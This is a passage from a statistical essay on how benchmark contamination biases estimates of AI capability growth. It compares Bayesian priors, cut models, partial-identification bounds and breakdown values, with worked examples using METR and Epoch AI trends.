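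Statisticians have disagreed about how much it matters if a quantity is non-identified, meaning that even unlimited data could not determine it. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" (quoted in San Martín and González, 2010). Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agreed that an analysis is always possible if all the priors are proper, meaning that their probabilities add up to 1. But he warned that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. With improper priors, the posterior may not be a probability distribution. That would happen here if the analyst chose flat, unlimited priors for both growth and drift, since any growth rate can fit the scores when combined with the right drift.

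Gustafson (2002), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability, and Prior Information*, shows exactly where learning stops. He rewrites the unknowns so that the data depend on only some of them. In the contamination model, the data depend on the measured growth $s = g + d$ and not separately on $d$. The posterior is then

$$p(s, d \mid \text{data}) = p(s \mid \text{data})\; p(d \mid s)$$

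The data change only the first factor. The second, $p(d \mid s)$, is the prior for drift at a given measured growth rate. If the prior on growth is flat and independent of drift, $p(d \mid s)$ equals the prior on drift, so the posterior for drift is the same as the prior however many AI models the analyst includes.

With an informative prior on growth, the posterior for drift can move even though the scores contain no evidence of contamination. Gustafson calls this indirect learning. Suppose the analyst in the constructed example used METR's original rate of 1.7 doublings a year as the prior mean for growth, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The measured rate of 3.0 is higher than the sum of expected growth and expected drift, so the model attributes part of the excess to each. Mean drift rises from 0.4 to 0.61, and its standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.26. The analyst has learned only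 that the measured rate was higher than expected, and the prior determined how much of the excess was attributed to contamination.

A change to the equations can also make the problem seem to disappear. If the analyst drops the factor $\alpha_b$ from the inflation term, drift adds the same log-odds $\delta$ per year on every benchmark, while real growth adds more on steep benchmarks than on shallow ones. The fit can then separate the two. But suppose that true growth is 12 points a year and that drift is worth 2 index points on every benchmark. Log-odds will rise by 1.12 a year on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and by 2.94 on one with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. Solving

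$$0.08\,g + \delta = 1.12, \qquad 0.21\,g + \delta = 2.94$$

gives growth of 14 and no drift. With enough data, the interval around this wrong answer would be narrow.

Gustafson's main example shows the risk of relying on weak identification. Researchers have two imperfect tests for an exposure, such as a past infection, and want to estimate how common it is. If the tests' error rates are unknown, the problem is non-identified. A standard solution is to split people into two groups and assume that the tests work equally well in both. This works only if the exposure is more common in one group. With 2,000 people and a true average prevalence of 30%, the typical error was about 12 percentage points when prevalence differed by 10 points between the groups, roughly double the error when it differed by 20.

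The contamination model has the same weakness when the clean and exposed benchmarks differ little in exposure. Suppose half the tasks in the constructed example are completely clean and half are fully exposed, and the standard error of the growth rate is 0.28 in each half. The difference between the halves then estimates the drift with a standard error of 0.40. If the "clean" half instead has an exposure of 0.8, and the analyst codes it as 0.8, the standard error of the drift rises to 2.0.

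In Gustafson's simulations, a rough prior often helped more than identification. He gave the non-identified model a prior belief that both tests were good but imperfect. In one setting, the model's typical error was 1.9 or 3.7 percentage points, depending on the exact prior, compared with 6.4 for the identified model with flat priors. However, the intervals were unreliable, since the same prior produced 80% credible intervals that contained the truth in every simulated sample in one setting and in only 4% of samples in another.

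### The constructed example as a Bayesian model

With a flat prior on growth and the normal prior on drift, the posterior for growth is normal, with a mean of 2.6 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.36. The 95% credible interval is 1.89 to 3.31 doublings a year. The mean corresponds to a doubling time of 4.6 months, and the interval to 3.6 to 6.3 months.

The repaired plug-in correction gave the same numbers, because with normal distributions and a flat prior on growth both methods add the same two variances. The Bayesian model is worth the extra work when exposure differs between benchmarks, when inflation has a floor at zero, or when scores near 0 or 100% make the normal approximation poor.

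Four times as many AI models would reduce the posterior standard deviation only to 0.32. With unlimited models it would still be 0.30, and the interval would run from 2.01 to 3.19.

Clean data can improve the estimate of drift, but only if there is enough of it. Suppose the analyst also has an independent set of clean tasks that is as thin as the private-only HCAST tasks, which had a standard error 6.9 times that of METR's full trend. In the example, that means a standard error of $6.9 \times 0.20 = 1.38$. The posterior standard deviation of growth becomes

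$$\left(\frac{1}{0.36^2} + \frac{1}{1.38^2}\right)^{-1/2} = 0.35$$

The posterior standard deviation barely falls, from 0.36 to 0.35. Even if the clean tasks showed growth of just 1.0 doubling a year, the combined estimate would fall only from 2.6 to 2.5. By contrast, a clean set with a standard error of 0.20 would halve the posterior standard deviation to about 0.17.

The prior on drift therefore largely determines the answer, as the following variations show.

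| Prior on drift (mean, standard deviation) | Growth, doublings a year (95% interval) | Doubling time, months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3 | 3.0 (2.29 to 3.71) | 4.0 (3.2 to 5.2) |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 2.6 (1.89 to 3.31) | 4.6 (3.6 to 6.3) |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 2.6 (1.36 to 3.84) | 4.6 (3.1 to 8.8) |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 2.2 (1.49 to 2.91) | 5.5 (4.1 to 8.0) |

The interval's 95% coverage is an average over the drift values the analyst thought possible. If the true drift is 0.4, intervals made this way contain the true growth rate more than 99.9% of the time. They contain it about 70% of the time if the true drift is 1.0, and 32% of the time if it is 1.2.

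Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found a related problem. When even unlimited data would only narrow an unknown to a range, Bayesian intervals from large samples leave out part of the estimated range. Suppose the analyst is sure only that drift lies between −0.2 and 1.0, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. With unlimited data and a measured rate of 3.0, growth could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.2, but the central 95% credible interval runs from 2.03 to 3.17. The interval leaves out the ends of the range only because of the prior, since they fit the data as well as the middle does. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated range and information about the conditional prior ($p(d \mid s)$ here) beside the credible interval.

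### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a joint model of this kind, but without an inflation term, to METR's January 2026 task set. The model estimates abilities, task difficulties and the trend, and it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, whereas METR's equation treats them as equally hard. Assuming exponential growth, the model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), which is close to METR's estimate.

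Besides exponential growth, the reanalysis fitted three other trend shapes. The quadratic curve and the power law both allow accelerating growth, while the S-curve levels off. All four shapes fit the data about equally well, but they give very different forecasts. The 95% interval for when horizons reach 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 under exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 under the quadratic curve. Under the S-curve, horizons almost never reach 125 years. After Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that there were older data, the author refitted all four shapes with them, and they still fit about equally well.

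The interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months therefore depends on assuming exponential growth, and the other shapes don't have a single doubling time. Accelerating inflation would make the choice of shape even harder, because it would bend the measured trend upwards, as accelerating progress would.

The author warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exactly known, and suggests that this "could be a big deal". ErnestScribbler's check of those times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the problem is probably minor for that estimate. Drift could matter more. A drift prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings a year would leave the doubling time at 4.3 months but widen the interval to about 3.4 to 5.8 months. Centring it on zero suits METR's tasks because they are mostly private.

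In the reanalysis, the author also tried a trend in which ability becomes infinite at some date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so the author concluded that the data were uninformative about it. Without comparing the two, a reader could easily have mistaken the range of dates for a finding.

### Signs that the inflation term has failed

The simplest check is to compare the prior and posterior for drift. If they are nearly the same, the scores have added nothing, and the analyst should say that the correction is an assumption. But *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the posterior can differ from the prior even when a quantity is not identified, and can resemble it when the quantity is identified but the data merely confirm the prior. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) adds that this kind of measure is meaningful only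 relative to the prior. A sharper prior can make the posterior more concentrated while reducing what the data contribute.

Data cloning is a more reliable test. The analyst refits the model with every score entered several times, as if each copy were independent data. The posterior variance of an identified quantity shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of copies. In the constructed example, 100 copies would cut the variance of measured growth from 0.04 to 0.0004 and leave the variance of drift at 0.09. With the informative prior on growth, the data indirectly narrow the estimate of drift, but drift still fails the test because its standard deviation would stop falling at 0.26.

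The analyst should also refit the model with other reasonable priors, as in the table above. The METR reanalysis skipped this step, expecting it to matter little because there was a lot of data. That reasoning is plausible for the doubling time but would not be safe for drift.

Slow or unstable computation is another symptom. Bayesian software usually explores the posterior in small steps, and this works poorly when a change in one unknown can offset a change in another. Epoch AI found that capability, difficulty and slope are correlated strongly enough that the default settings need about 12,000 draws per run. The problem is worse for growth and drift, which offset each other one for one. Sampling $s$ and $d$ and then calculating $g = s - d$ helps, but it only speeds up the computation.

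A poorly fitting inflation term can also distort predicted scores on clean benchmarks. Suppose an AI model has eight exposed benchmarks and two clean ones, all with equal weight and a slope of 0.08. Contamination inflates its exposed scores by 6 index points, but a tight prior limits the inflation term to 2. The other 4 points look like capability on eight of the ten benchmarks, so the fit raises the model's estimated capability by 3.2 points. Its predicted scores on the clean benchmarks are then about 6 percentage points too high near the middle of the curve. If newer AI models keep scoring below their predictions on clean benchmarks, the inflation term is probably too small for them.

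An inflation term that is too flexible can cause the opposite error. It can absorb a developer's real strength in one field, which is then mistaken for contamination. A useful check is to estimate capabilities from the clean benchmarks alone and compare them with the full model's estimates.

### Cutting the feedback

When exposed and trusted scores disagree, the analyst can stop the exposed scores from influencing the capability estimate. Statisticians call this a cut model. They divide the full model into modules and let information flow from the trusted module to the suspect one but not back. *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (Plummer, 2015) cites a software manual that compares the cut to a valve.

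Let $Z$ be the scores on clean benchmarks, $W$ the scores on exposed ones, $C$ the capabilities and growth trend, and $\eta$ everything that concerns only the exposed benchmarks, including their inflation. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together*, write the full posterior for the trusted part as a product, which here is

$$p(C \mid Z, W) \;\propto\; p(C \mid Z) \times p(W \mid C)$$

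The last factor is the feedback. The cut model drops it and uses

$$p_{\text{cut}}(C, \eta \mid Z, W) = p(C \mid Z)\; p(\eta \mid C, W)$$

The clean scores alone now determine the growth estimate. The analyst can still estimate inflation on the exposed benchmarks, and those estimates include the uncertainty about capability.

Feedback can change a result substantially. Plummer used surveys of human papillomavirus infection and cervical cancer records from 13 countries to estimate how steeply cancer rates rise with infection. In the full model, the cancer records also affected the estimated infection rates, through an assumed relationship that Plummer calls speculative. The posteriors for the steepness with and without this feedback hardly overlapped.

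Cutting reduces precision, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes it as a trade-off between bias and variance. In the constructed example, the trade would be a bad one because only the small clean subset would determine growth. The standard deviation would rise from 0.35 to 1.38 doublings a year, and the 95% interval would extend 2.7 doublings a year to either side of the estimate. Unless the clean subset showed exceptionally fast growth, the analyst could not rule out that horizons had stopped growing.

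A cut in a different place has a smaller downside. The analyst can trust the evidence on drift, such as gaps from a re-created test, and stop the trend data from changing the drift estimate, which prevents indirect learning. With the growth prior centred on 1.7, the full model moves drift from 0.4 to 0.61 and estimates growth at 2.29 (standard deviation 0.29). The cut model keeps drift at 0.4 and estimates growth at 2.48 (standard deviation 0.32). With a flat prior on growth, this cut makes no difference.

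Partial cuts are also possible. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) describes a method by Carmona and Nicholls in which a parameter $\gamma$ ranges from 0 (the cut model) to 1 (the full model). Intermediate values reduce the weight of the suspect data by raising their likelihood to the power $\gamma$. Applying this to the exposed tasks in the constructed example gives a standard deviation of growth of 0.40 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.62 at $\gamma = 0.1$. Jacob and colleagues suggest choosing between full and cut models by how well they predict data. Here the analyst could hold back some clean scores and see which model predicts them better, but a small clean subset has few to spare.

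Cut models are also harder to compute. Plummer showed that the built-in cut function of OpenBUGS, a widely used program, doesn't converge to a well-defined distribution. Three of its sampling methods gave three different answers for the same cut model. He recommends multiple imputation as a safe alternative. For a cut that protects the clean benchmarks, the analyst would draw a set of capabilities from the clean fit, hold it fixed while fitting the exposed benchmarks, repeat this many times and pool the results. A cut that protects the evidence on drift needs only the same multiple imputation that repairs a plug-in correction.

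## Bounding the growth rate without a prior

An analyst who can't defend a prior on drift may still be able to defend limits on it. For instance, they may be confident that drift lies between 0 and 1.0 doublings a year but have no view on which values in that range are more likely. Partial identification, an approach that the economist Charles Manski has developed since 1989, uses only such limits. It produces an identified set, which contains every growth rate compatible with unlimited data and the stated assumptions but doesn't rank those rates.

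Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates sampling error, which would vanish with unlimited data, from identification problems, which only better data or stronger assumptions can reduce. The analyst therefore first works out the identified set as if the measured growth rate were exact, and then allows for sampling error.

### Bounds on a single score

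Suppose a model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly. The analyst is sure that at most 10% of the questions leaked into its training data, but doesn't know which ones. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, derived bounds for problems like this, where an unknown part of the data is wrong but its share has a known limit. If $Q$ is the measured score and $\lambda$ is the largest possible share of leaked questions, accuracy on the questions that did not leak satisfies

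$$\frac{Q-\lambda}{1-\lambda} \;\le\; \text{accuracy on unleaked questions} \;\le\; \frac{Q}{1-\lambda}$$

On a test of 1,000 questions, the model answered 800 correctly. If 100 of the questions leaked, its accuracy on the other 900 is between 77.8% and 88.9%. The low end is correct if the model got all the leaked questions right, which leaves 700 correct answers among the other 900, and the high end is correct if it got all the leaked questions wrong, which leaves 800.

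Accuracy on the whole test without leakage is a different quantity because it covers all 1,000 questions, including the 100 that leaked. The scores don't show how the model would have done on those 100 if it hadn't seen them, so the range is $Q-\lambda$ to $Q+\lambda$, or 70% to 90%. Values above 80% are possible only if leakage made the model fail questions that it would otherwise have solved. If leakage can only help, the range narrows to 70% to 80%. The wider range would still contain the truth, but it would no longer be sharp, meaning that it would include values that the assumptions rule out.

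The two accuracies are equal if questions leak at random. If we also assume that leakage can only help, the range narrows to between 77.8% and 80%. But leaks are probably not random, since easy, formulaic questions are more likely to recur online. An analyst who drops suspect questions is estimating accuracy on the unleaked ones. For a growth rate, accuracy on the whole test is usually the better target. Different questions may have leaked to different models, so each model's unleaked questions would form a different test.

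Horowitz and Manski (1992) applied the bounds to American incomes in an earlier version of the article, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*. The Census Bureau fills in missing answers with its own estimates, and it did so for at most 12.1% of households in the 1989 figures. According to those figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below \$30,000. With no assumption about the missing answers, the share could be from 44.8% to 58.6% among households that answered fully, and from 39.4% to 63.6% among all households.

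### From scores to the slope

The logistic curve converts a range of scores into a range of capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 per index point, scores of 70% and 80% are 6.7 index points apart. If leakage can only raise scores, the model's inflation on that benchmark is between 0 and 6.7 points.

Once every model has such a range, the analyst can find the lowest and highest possible growth rates. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives the general solution for a line through points whose heights are known only within limits. The line is flattest when every point after the average date is as low as possible and every point before it is as high as possible. True growth is therefore lowest if the later models have the most inflation and the earlier ones have none, and highest if the reverse is true. If every model's inflation lies between 0 and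 $M$, the limits on drift are

$$-M \sum_{t_m > \bar t} w_m \;\le\; d \;\le\; M \sum_{t_m > \bar t} w_m$$

where $w_m$ are the weights from the bias formula. For nine models at three-month intervals, the four latest have weights that add up to two thirds. If inflation can be as high as 3 doublings, which would overstate a model's time horizon eightfold, drift can be as high as 2.0 doublings a year.

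In this worst case, inflation jumps from zero to its maximum in the middle of the series, which would require every developer to start training on the test material at about the same time. That is hard to believe, but a limit on the level of inflation doesn't exclude it.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Molinari recommends starting with the data alone, then adding assumptions in steps and reporting the identified set at each step, so readers can see what each assumption contributes. The table does this for the constructed example, supposing the measured rate of 3.0 doublings a year comes from nine models at three-month intervals.

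| Assumptions so far | Drift, doublings a year | Growth, doublings a year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | any | any |
| Every model's inflation is between 0 and 3 doublings | −2.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 2.4 to 12 |
| It also never falls from one model to the next | 0 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 4.0 to 12 |
| It also rises by at most 0.25 doublings from one model to the next | 0 to 1.0 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 |

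The last assumption limits how fast inflation can rise, which rules out the sudden jump. Inflation can still rise in some quarters and stay flat in others, and the fitted drift will be between 0 and 1.0. The assumption also makes the limit of 3 doublings redundant, because only changes in inflation affect the slope.

Manski and Pepper used limits of this kind to study American laws that let people carry concealed handguns. As Molinari describes, a single estimate of the laws' effect on crime would have required assuming that certain features were constant across states and years. Manski and Pepper assumed only that these features varied within stated limits, and reported the bounds for several combinations of limits. *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) takes a similar approach to studies that compare places with and without a new policy. Such studies normally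 assume that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, but Rambachan and Roth instead limit how far the trends may have diverged.

In the constructed example, the assumption that inflation never falls is the hardest to defend, given the evidence of a shrinking effect on SWE-bench Verified. It is also the only reason growth can't be above 3.0. If inflation can fall by up to 0.05 doublings from one model to the next, drift could be as low as −0.2 and growth as high as 3.2.

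An assumption about direction alone bounds growth on only one side. If inflation never falls but has no upper limit, growth could be anything up to 3.0. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, found a more extreme case, in which researchers use a language model to label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, and want to know what share is really toxic. The seemingly reasonable assumption that toxic texts are labeled toxic at least as often as harmless ones leaves every share from 0 to 100% possible, because it allows for labels unrelated to the truth.

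Numerical limits on the labelling errors narrow the range. Suppose a language model labels 30% of texts as toxic, and a check against known cases shows that it correctly labels at least 80% of toxic texts and at least 90% of harmless ones. The formulas of Chen and colleagues then put the true share between 22% and 37.5%. For growth rates, re-created tests can serve as the known cases, but current estimates of drift from such tests are too imprecise to give narrow limits.

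### Combining several sets of bounds

If two benchmarks measure the same growth rate, the true rate must lie in the overlap of their identified sets. Suppose a second, mostly private task set shows growth of 2.3 doublings a year, with drift between 0 and 0.4. Its identified set is 1.9 to 2.3. The first benchmark's set is 2.0 to 3.0, so the overlap is 2.0 to 2.3.

A wide set can contribute more than a narrow one. Manski gives an example with three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it is between 50% and 60%, and the two widest ranges alone determine this result.

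If the sets don't overlap, and sampling error can't explain the gap between them, at least one assumption is wrong. For example, Kwa and colleagues measured growth of 2.6 doublings a year on METR's own tasks and 5.2 on SWE-bench Verified. With drift between 0 and 1.0 on both, the identified sets would be 1.6 to 2.6 and 4.2 to 5.2. Either drift on SWE-bench Verified was much larger than 1.0, or the two benchmarks don't measure the same growth rate. Kwa and colleagues have doubts about the human task times for SWE-bench Verified, which points to the second explanation.

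### Allowing for sampling error

The identified set of 2.0 to 3.0 treats the measured rate as exact, but it has a standard error of 0.20. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed how to extend the set so that the resulting interval contains the true value with a chosen probability. If the set has width $\Delta$ and both its ends have standard error $s$, the interval extends $C \times s$ beyond each end, where $C$ solves

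$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{\Delta}{s}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95$$

In the example, $\Delta/s$ is 5, so the first term is practically 1 and $C$ is 1.645. The 95% interval runs from $2.0 - 1.645 \times 0.20$ to $3.0 + 1.645 \times 0.20$, or 1.67 to 3.33 doublings a year. The doubling time is between 3.6 and 7.2 months.

The multiplier is smaller than the usual 1.96 because the true rate can be close to only one end of a wide set. Suppose drift is 1.0, so that the true rate is at the bottom of the set. The interval misses it if the measured rate is too high by more than 1.645 standard errors, which has a probability of 5%. The interval can also miss it if the measured rate is too low by more than six standard errors, but that probability is negligible, so the whole 5% can go to one side.

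When the set is narrow, errors on both sides matter again. If drift were between 0 and 0.1, the formula would give a multiplier of 1.77, and with no uncertainty about drift it gives 1.96. Imbens and Manski built in this adjustment because a fixed multiplier of 1.645 would absurdly give a narrower interval to an analyst with a tiny doubt about drift than to one with no doubt.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the method also relies on an unusually precise estimate of the set's width, an assumption Imbens and Manski had not stated. This is no problem in the constructed example, because the analyst chose the limits on drift and the width is exactly 1.0. But if the limits come from a re-created test, they have their own sampling error, which the interval must account for.

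In *Plausibly Exogenous*, Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012) propose a simpler method for a related problem in economics, where an estimate relies on the assumption that some outside factor affects the outcome through only one channel. They allow the factor to have some direct effect as well, calculate an ordinary confidence interval for each size of that effect, and take the union of the intervals. The results remained informative in two of their three applications (retirement saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling) even when they relaxed the assumption substantially.

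To bound the growth rate, the analyst subtracts each possible drift from the estimate and computes the usual 95% interval. The interval is 2.61 to 3.39 doublings a year with a drift of 0, and 1.61 to 2.39 with a drift of 1.0. Drifts between 0 and 1.0 give intervals that cover the gap between these two, so the union is 1.61 to 3.39 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 3.5 to 7.5 months.

The union is slightly wider than the Imbens–Manski interval because it uses 1.96 standard errors at each end. If drift is at one of its limits, the union contains the true rate 97.5% of the time instead of 95%. In this example, it also contains the whole identified set 95% of the time, which is a stronger guarantee than containing the true rate. The union needs no special formula and still works if the standard error depends on the assumed drift, as when the analyst refits a complicated model for each value.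 The Imbens–Manski interval is better if the only aim is to contain the true growth rate.

Quadrupling the number of models would halve the margin at each end of the Imbens–Manski interval, from 0.33 to 0.16 doublings a year, but the identified set between the margins would still be 1.0 doublings a year wide.

The same calculation works for Epoch AI's index. The 13 models that led it between September 2024 and June 2026 gained 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of about 0.6. Suppose inflation changed steadily and was always between 0 and 3 index points. Drift is then at most 1.7 points a year in either direction, and the identified set is 12.5 to 15.9. With a multiplier of 1.28, the 90% interval is 11.7 to 16.7 points a year, compared with 13 to 15.3 for the ordinary 90% interval.

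### Why a Bayesian interval can lie inside the identified set

Moon and Schorfheide found that a credible interval can leave out the ends of the identified set. How much it leaves out depends on the shape of the prior. With unlimited data, a measured rate of 3.0 and a uniform prior on drift between 0 and 1.0, the 95% interval for growth is 2.025 to 2.975. If the prior instead peaks at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at both limits, the interval is 2.11 to 2.89.

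With sampling error, the two approaches also differ in coverage. With a standard error of 0.20, the equal-probability prior gives a 95% credible interval of 1.84 to 3.16, narrower than the Imbens–Manski interval of 1.67 to 3.33. But the credible interval's 95% coverage is only an average over the drifts that the prior allows. If drift is at one of the limits, such intervals contain the true rate only about 78% of the time. The Imbens–Manski interval is designed to contain it at least 95% of the time at every drift within the limits.

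An analyst who believes the prior has no reason to prefer the wider interval. But assigning equal probabilities isn't a neutral way to express ignorance, because the result depends on whether they are assigned to growth rates or doubling times. If all growth rates between 2.0 and 3.0 doublings a year are equally likely, the doubling time has a 60% chance of being between 4 and 5 months. If all doubling times between 4 and 6 months are equally likely, that chance is 50%. Bounds don't have this problem, because 2.0 to 3.0 doublings a year and doubling times of 4 to 6 months describe the same range.

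### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Many researchers dislike bounds because they are wide. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a cautious worst-case analysis for surveys in which some people don't respond. Manski recounts that Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Others object that decision makers want a single number. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) tells a possibly apocryphal story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." When Manski presented his first bounds in 1988, the economist Jerry Hausman told him that "the client needs a point".

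Manski answers with what he calls the law of decreasing credibility. An analyst can always narrow a result by making stronger assumptions, but the result is then less believable. For example, assuming zero drift narrows the set from 2.0 to 3.0 down to exactly 3.0, without any new evidence about contamination. People who disagree about the size of the drift may still accept that it lies between 0 and 1.0, so they can agree on the bounds. If the bounds are wide, Manski thinks researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like.

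Manski also doubts the claim that decision makers can't handle ranges, since surveys of expectations show that most people can make sensible probabilistic predictions. His main example of false precision is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 forecast for the health care reform. The office predicted that the reform would reduce deficits by \$138 billion over ten years and gave no margin of error. For the following decade it gave only a broad range, saying that detailed yearly projections that far ahead would be too uncertain to be meaningful. Manski points out that uncertainty doesn't begin abruptly after ten years.

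A more serious objection is that the limits are judgements. An analyst who puts drift between 0 and 1.0 treats 0.99 as possible and 1.01 as impossible, which nobody believes. Unlike limits, a prior can express gradual doubt. Manski accepts that credibility is subjective and that researchers may disagree about it indefinitely. Horowitz and Manski considered the related complaint that their bounds, unlike an ordinary estimate, require a researcher to name a maximum share of errors. They replied that without such a maximum, nobody can tell how far off the ordinary estimate might be.

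This reply shows that leaving out the limits doesn't avoid the judgement, but it doesn't show how to choose them. This is a limited problem in practice, because readers can easily substitute their own limits. Raising the upper limit on drift by 0.1 lowers the bottom of the interval by 0.1 and changes nothing else. With a prior, readers who disagree usually have to redo the calculation.

Setting limits slightly too narrow does moderate harm, because the allowance for sampling error also covers part of the mistake. The Imbens–Manski interval with an upper limit of 1.0 contains the true growth rate 74% of the time if drift is actually 1.2, but only 20% of the time if drift is 1.5. An analyst who is unsure whether the limit should be 1.0 or 1.5 should therefore use 1.5, which lowers the bottom of the interval from 1.67 to 1.17 doublings a year and raises the longest doubling time from 7.2 to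 10.3 months.

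## Stating how much contamination would overturn a conclusion

To bound a growth rate, an analyst has to set a limit on drift, and some readers will reject whatever limit is chosen. The analyst can instead start from a conclusion, such as "time horizons double in under 7 months", and work out the smallest drift that would overturn it, called the breakdown value. Readers can then compare this value with the drift they find plausible.

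Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, trace the concept to the 1995 article in which Horowitz and Manski derived their bounds. Masten and Poirier also point out that with unlimited data, bounds and breakdown values contain the same information. If the breakdown value is 1.29 doublings a year, for example, the conclusion holds for every upper limit on drift below 1.29.

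### Finding the breakdown value

The analyst first turns the conclusion into a threshold $g^*$ for the growth rate. A doubling time under 7 months means growth above 12/7, or 1.714 doublings a year. True growth is the measured rate minus drift, so the estimate reaches the threshold when drift equals

$$b_{\text{estimate}} = \hat g - g^* = 3.000 - 1.714 = 1.29$$

Sampling error makes the conclusion doubtful at a smaller drift. The lower end of the 95% interval reaches the threshold at

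$$b_{\text{edge}} = \hat g - 1.96\,\text{SE} - g^* = 2.608 - 1.714 = 0.89$$

If drift is below 0.89 doublings a year, the whole corrected interval for the doubling time is under 7 months, which supports the conclusion. Between 0.89 and 1.29, the best estimate is still under 7 months, but the interval extends above 7 months. Above 1.29, the best estimate is over 7 months, which contradicts the conclusion.

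The claim concerns only one side of the interval, so the analyst could also use a one-sided 95% limit, which uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. This would raise the second value from 0.89 to 0.96. Masten and Poirier use one-sided limits because the aim is to find the assumptions under which a conclusion holds. Adding more models would also raise the second value, but never above 1.29.

### Comparing it with measured inflation

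A drift of 0.89 doublings a year is easier to judge as inflation in particular models. If inflation rose steadily at that rate for two years, it would overstate the newest model's horizon by 1.8 doublings, or a factor of 3.5, more than the oldest model's. On the curve that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, this would raise a model's success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to about 68%. A drift of 1.29 would raise it to about 74%, a gain about as large as the one small models made when Opoku and Banahene trained them on the test questions.

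If only a few models' scores are inflated, the inflation would have to be larger to overturn the conclusion. In a series of nine models at three-month intervals, a drift of 0.89 requires inflation of 1.3 doublings in each of the four newest models. If only the newest model's score is inflated, the same drift requires 3.4 doublings, which would overstate that model's horizon tenfold.

GSM1k allows a rough comparison with real data. Its seven closed models give an estimated drift of 1.9 index points a year, equivalent to about 0.37 doublings a year on METR's curve (95% interval −0.3 to 1.0). The estimate is well below 0.89, but the interval extends slightly past it, so the data don't quite rule out a drift that would make the conclusion uncertain. The whole interval is below 1.29. The comparison assumes that score inflation on grade-school maths in 2023 and 2024 resembles score inflation on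 recent software tasks, which is questionable.

The same calculation works for published trends. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, and the slow end of its interval is 161 days. For the claim that the doubling time is under 7 months (213 days), the breakdown values are 1.07 doublings a year for the estimate and 0.55 for the slow end. On METR's older task set, the doubling time was 165 days with a slow end of 211, which gives breakdown values of 0.50 and 0.02. Almost any positive drift would therefore have made the older result uncertain. Breakdown values change whenever the measured rate does.

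### Why acceleration is easier to overturn

Suppose the analyst also measured growth of 2.0 doublings a year in an earlier period, again with a standard error of 0.20, and concludes that growth accelerated. Constant drift cancels in this comparison, so the breakdown value is now the smallest rise in drift between the two periods that would overturn the conclusion.

The measured increase is 1.0 doublings a year. If the two sampling errors are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.20^2} = 0.28$, and its 95% interval is 0.45 to 1.55. A rise in drift of 0.45 doublings a year would therefore make the acceleration statistically uncertain, because the interval would reach zero, and a rise of 1.0 would reduce the estimated acceleration to zero.

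Both values are lower than for the doubling time because the estimate is closer to its threshold (1.0 away instead of 1.29) and its interval is wider (0.55 to either side instead of 0.39). The interval is wider because a difference between two growth rates contains the sampling error of both. If drift was zero in the earlier period and 0.45 in the later one, two years of the later drift would overstate the newest horizon by a factor of 1.9, compared with 3.5 for the doubling-time claim.

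The change in drift is also harder to measure than drift itself. Even if re-created tests gave the drift in each period with a standard error of 0.3, the change would have a standard error of 0.42, almost as large as the breakdown value of 0.45. An analyst with only one series of gaps would have to split it into two halves, each with half the models and half the time span. The difference between the two slopes would then have about four times the standard error of the slope for the whole series, so a standard error of 0.3 for the overall drift would mean one of about 1.2 for the change. The seven closed models in GSM1k cover only 14 months, so they provide almost no evidence on whether drift has risen.

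Some claims of acceleration would take more contamination to overturn. Epoch AI estimates that capability grew by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Drift would have to be 7 points a year higher after that date to account for the whole increase. If drift was zero before then, the newest models would have about 14 points of inflation after two years, enough to raise a true score of 50% to about 75% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08. Inflation this large would have to affect most of the benchmarks in the index. A smaller rise in drift could still shrink the increase substantially or make it statistically uncertain.

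### From smoking to robustness values

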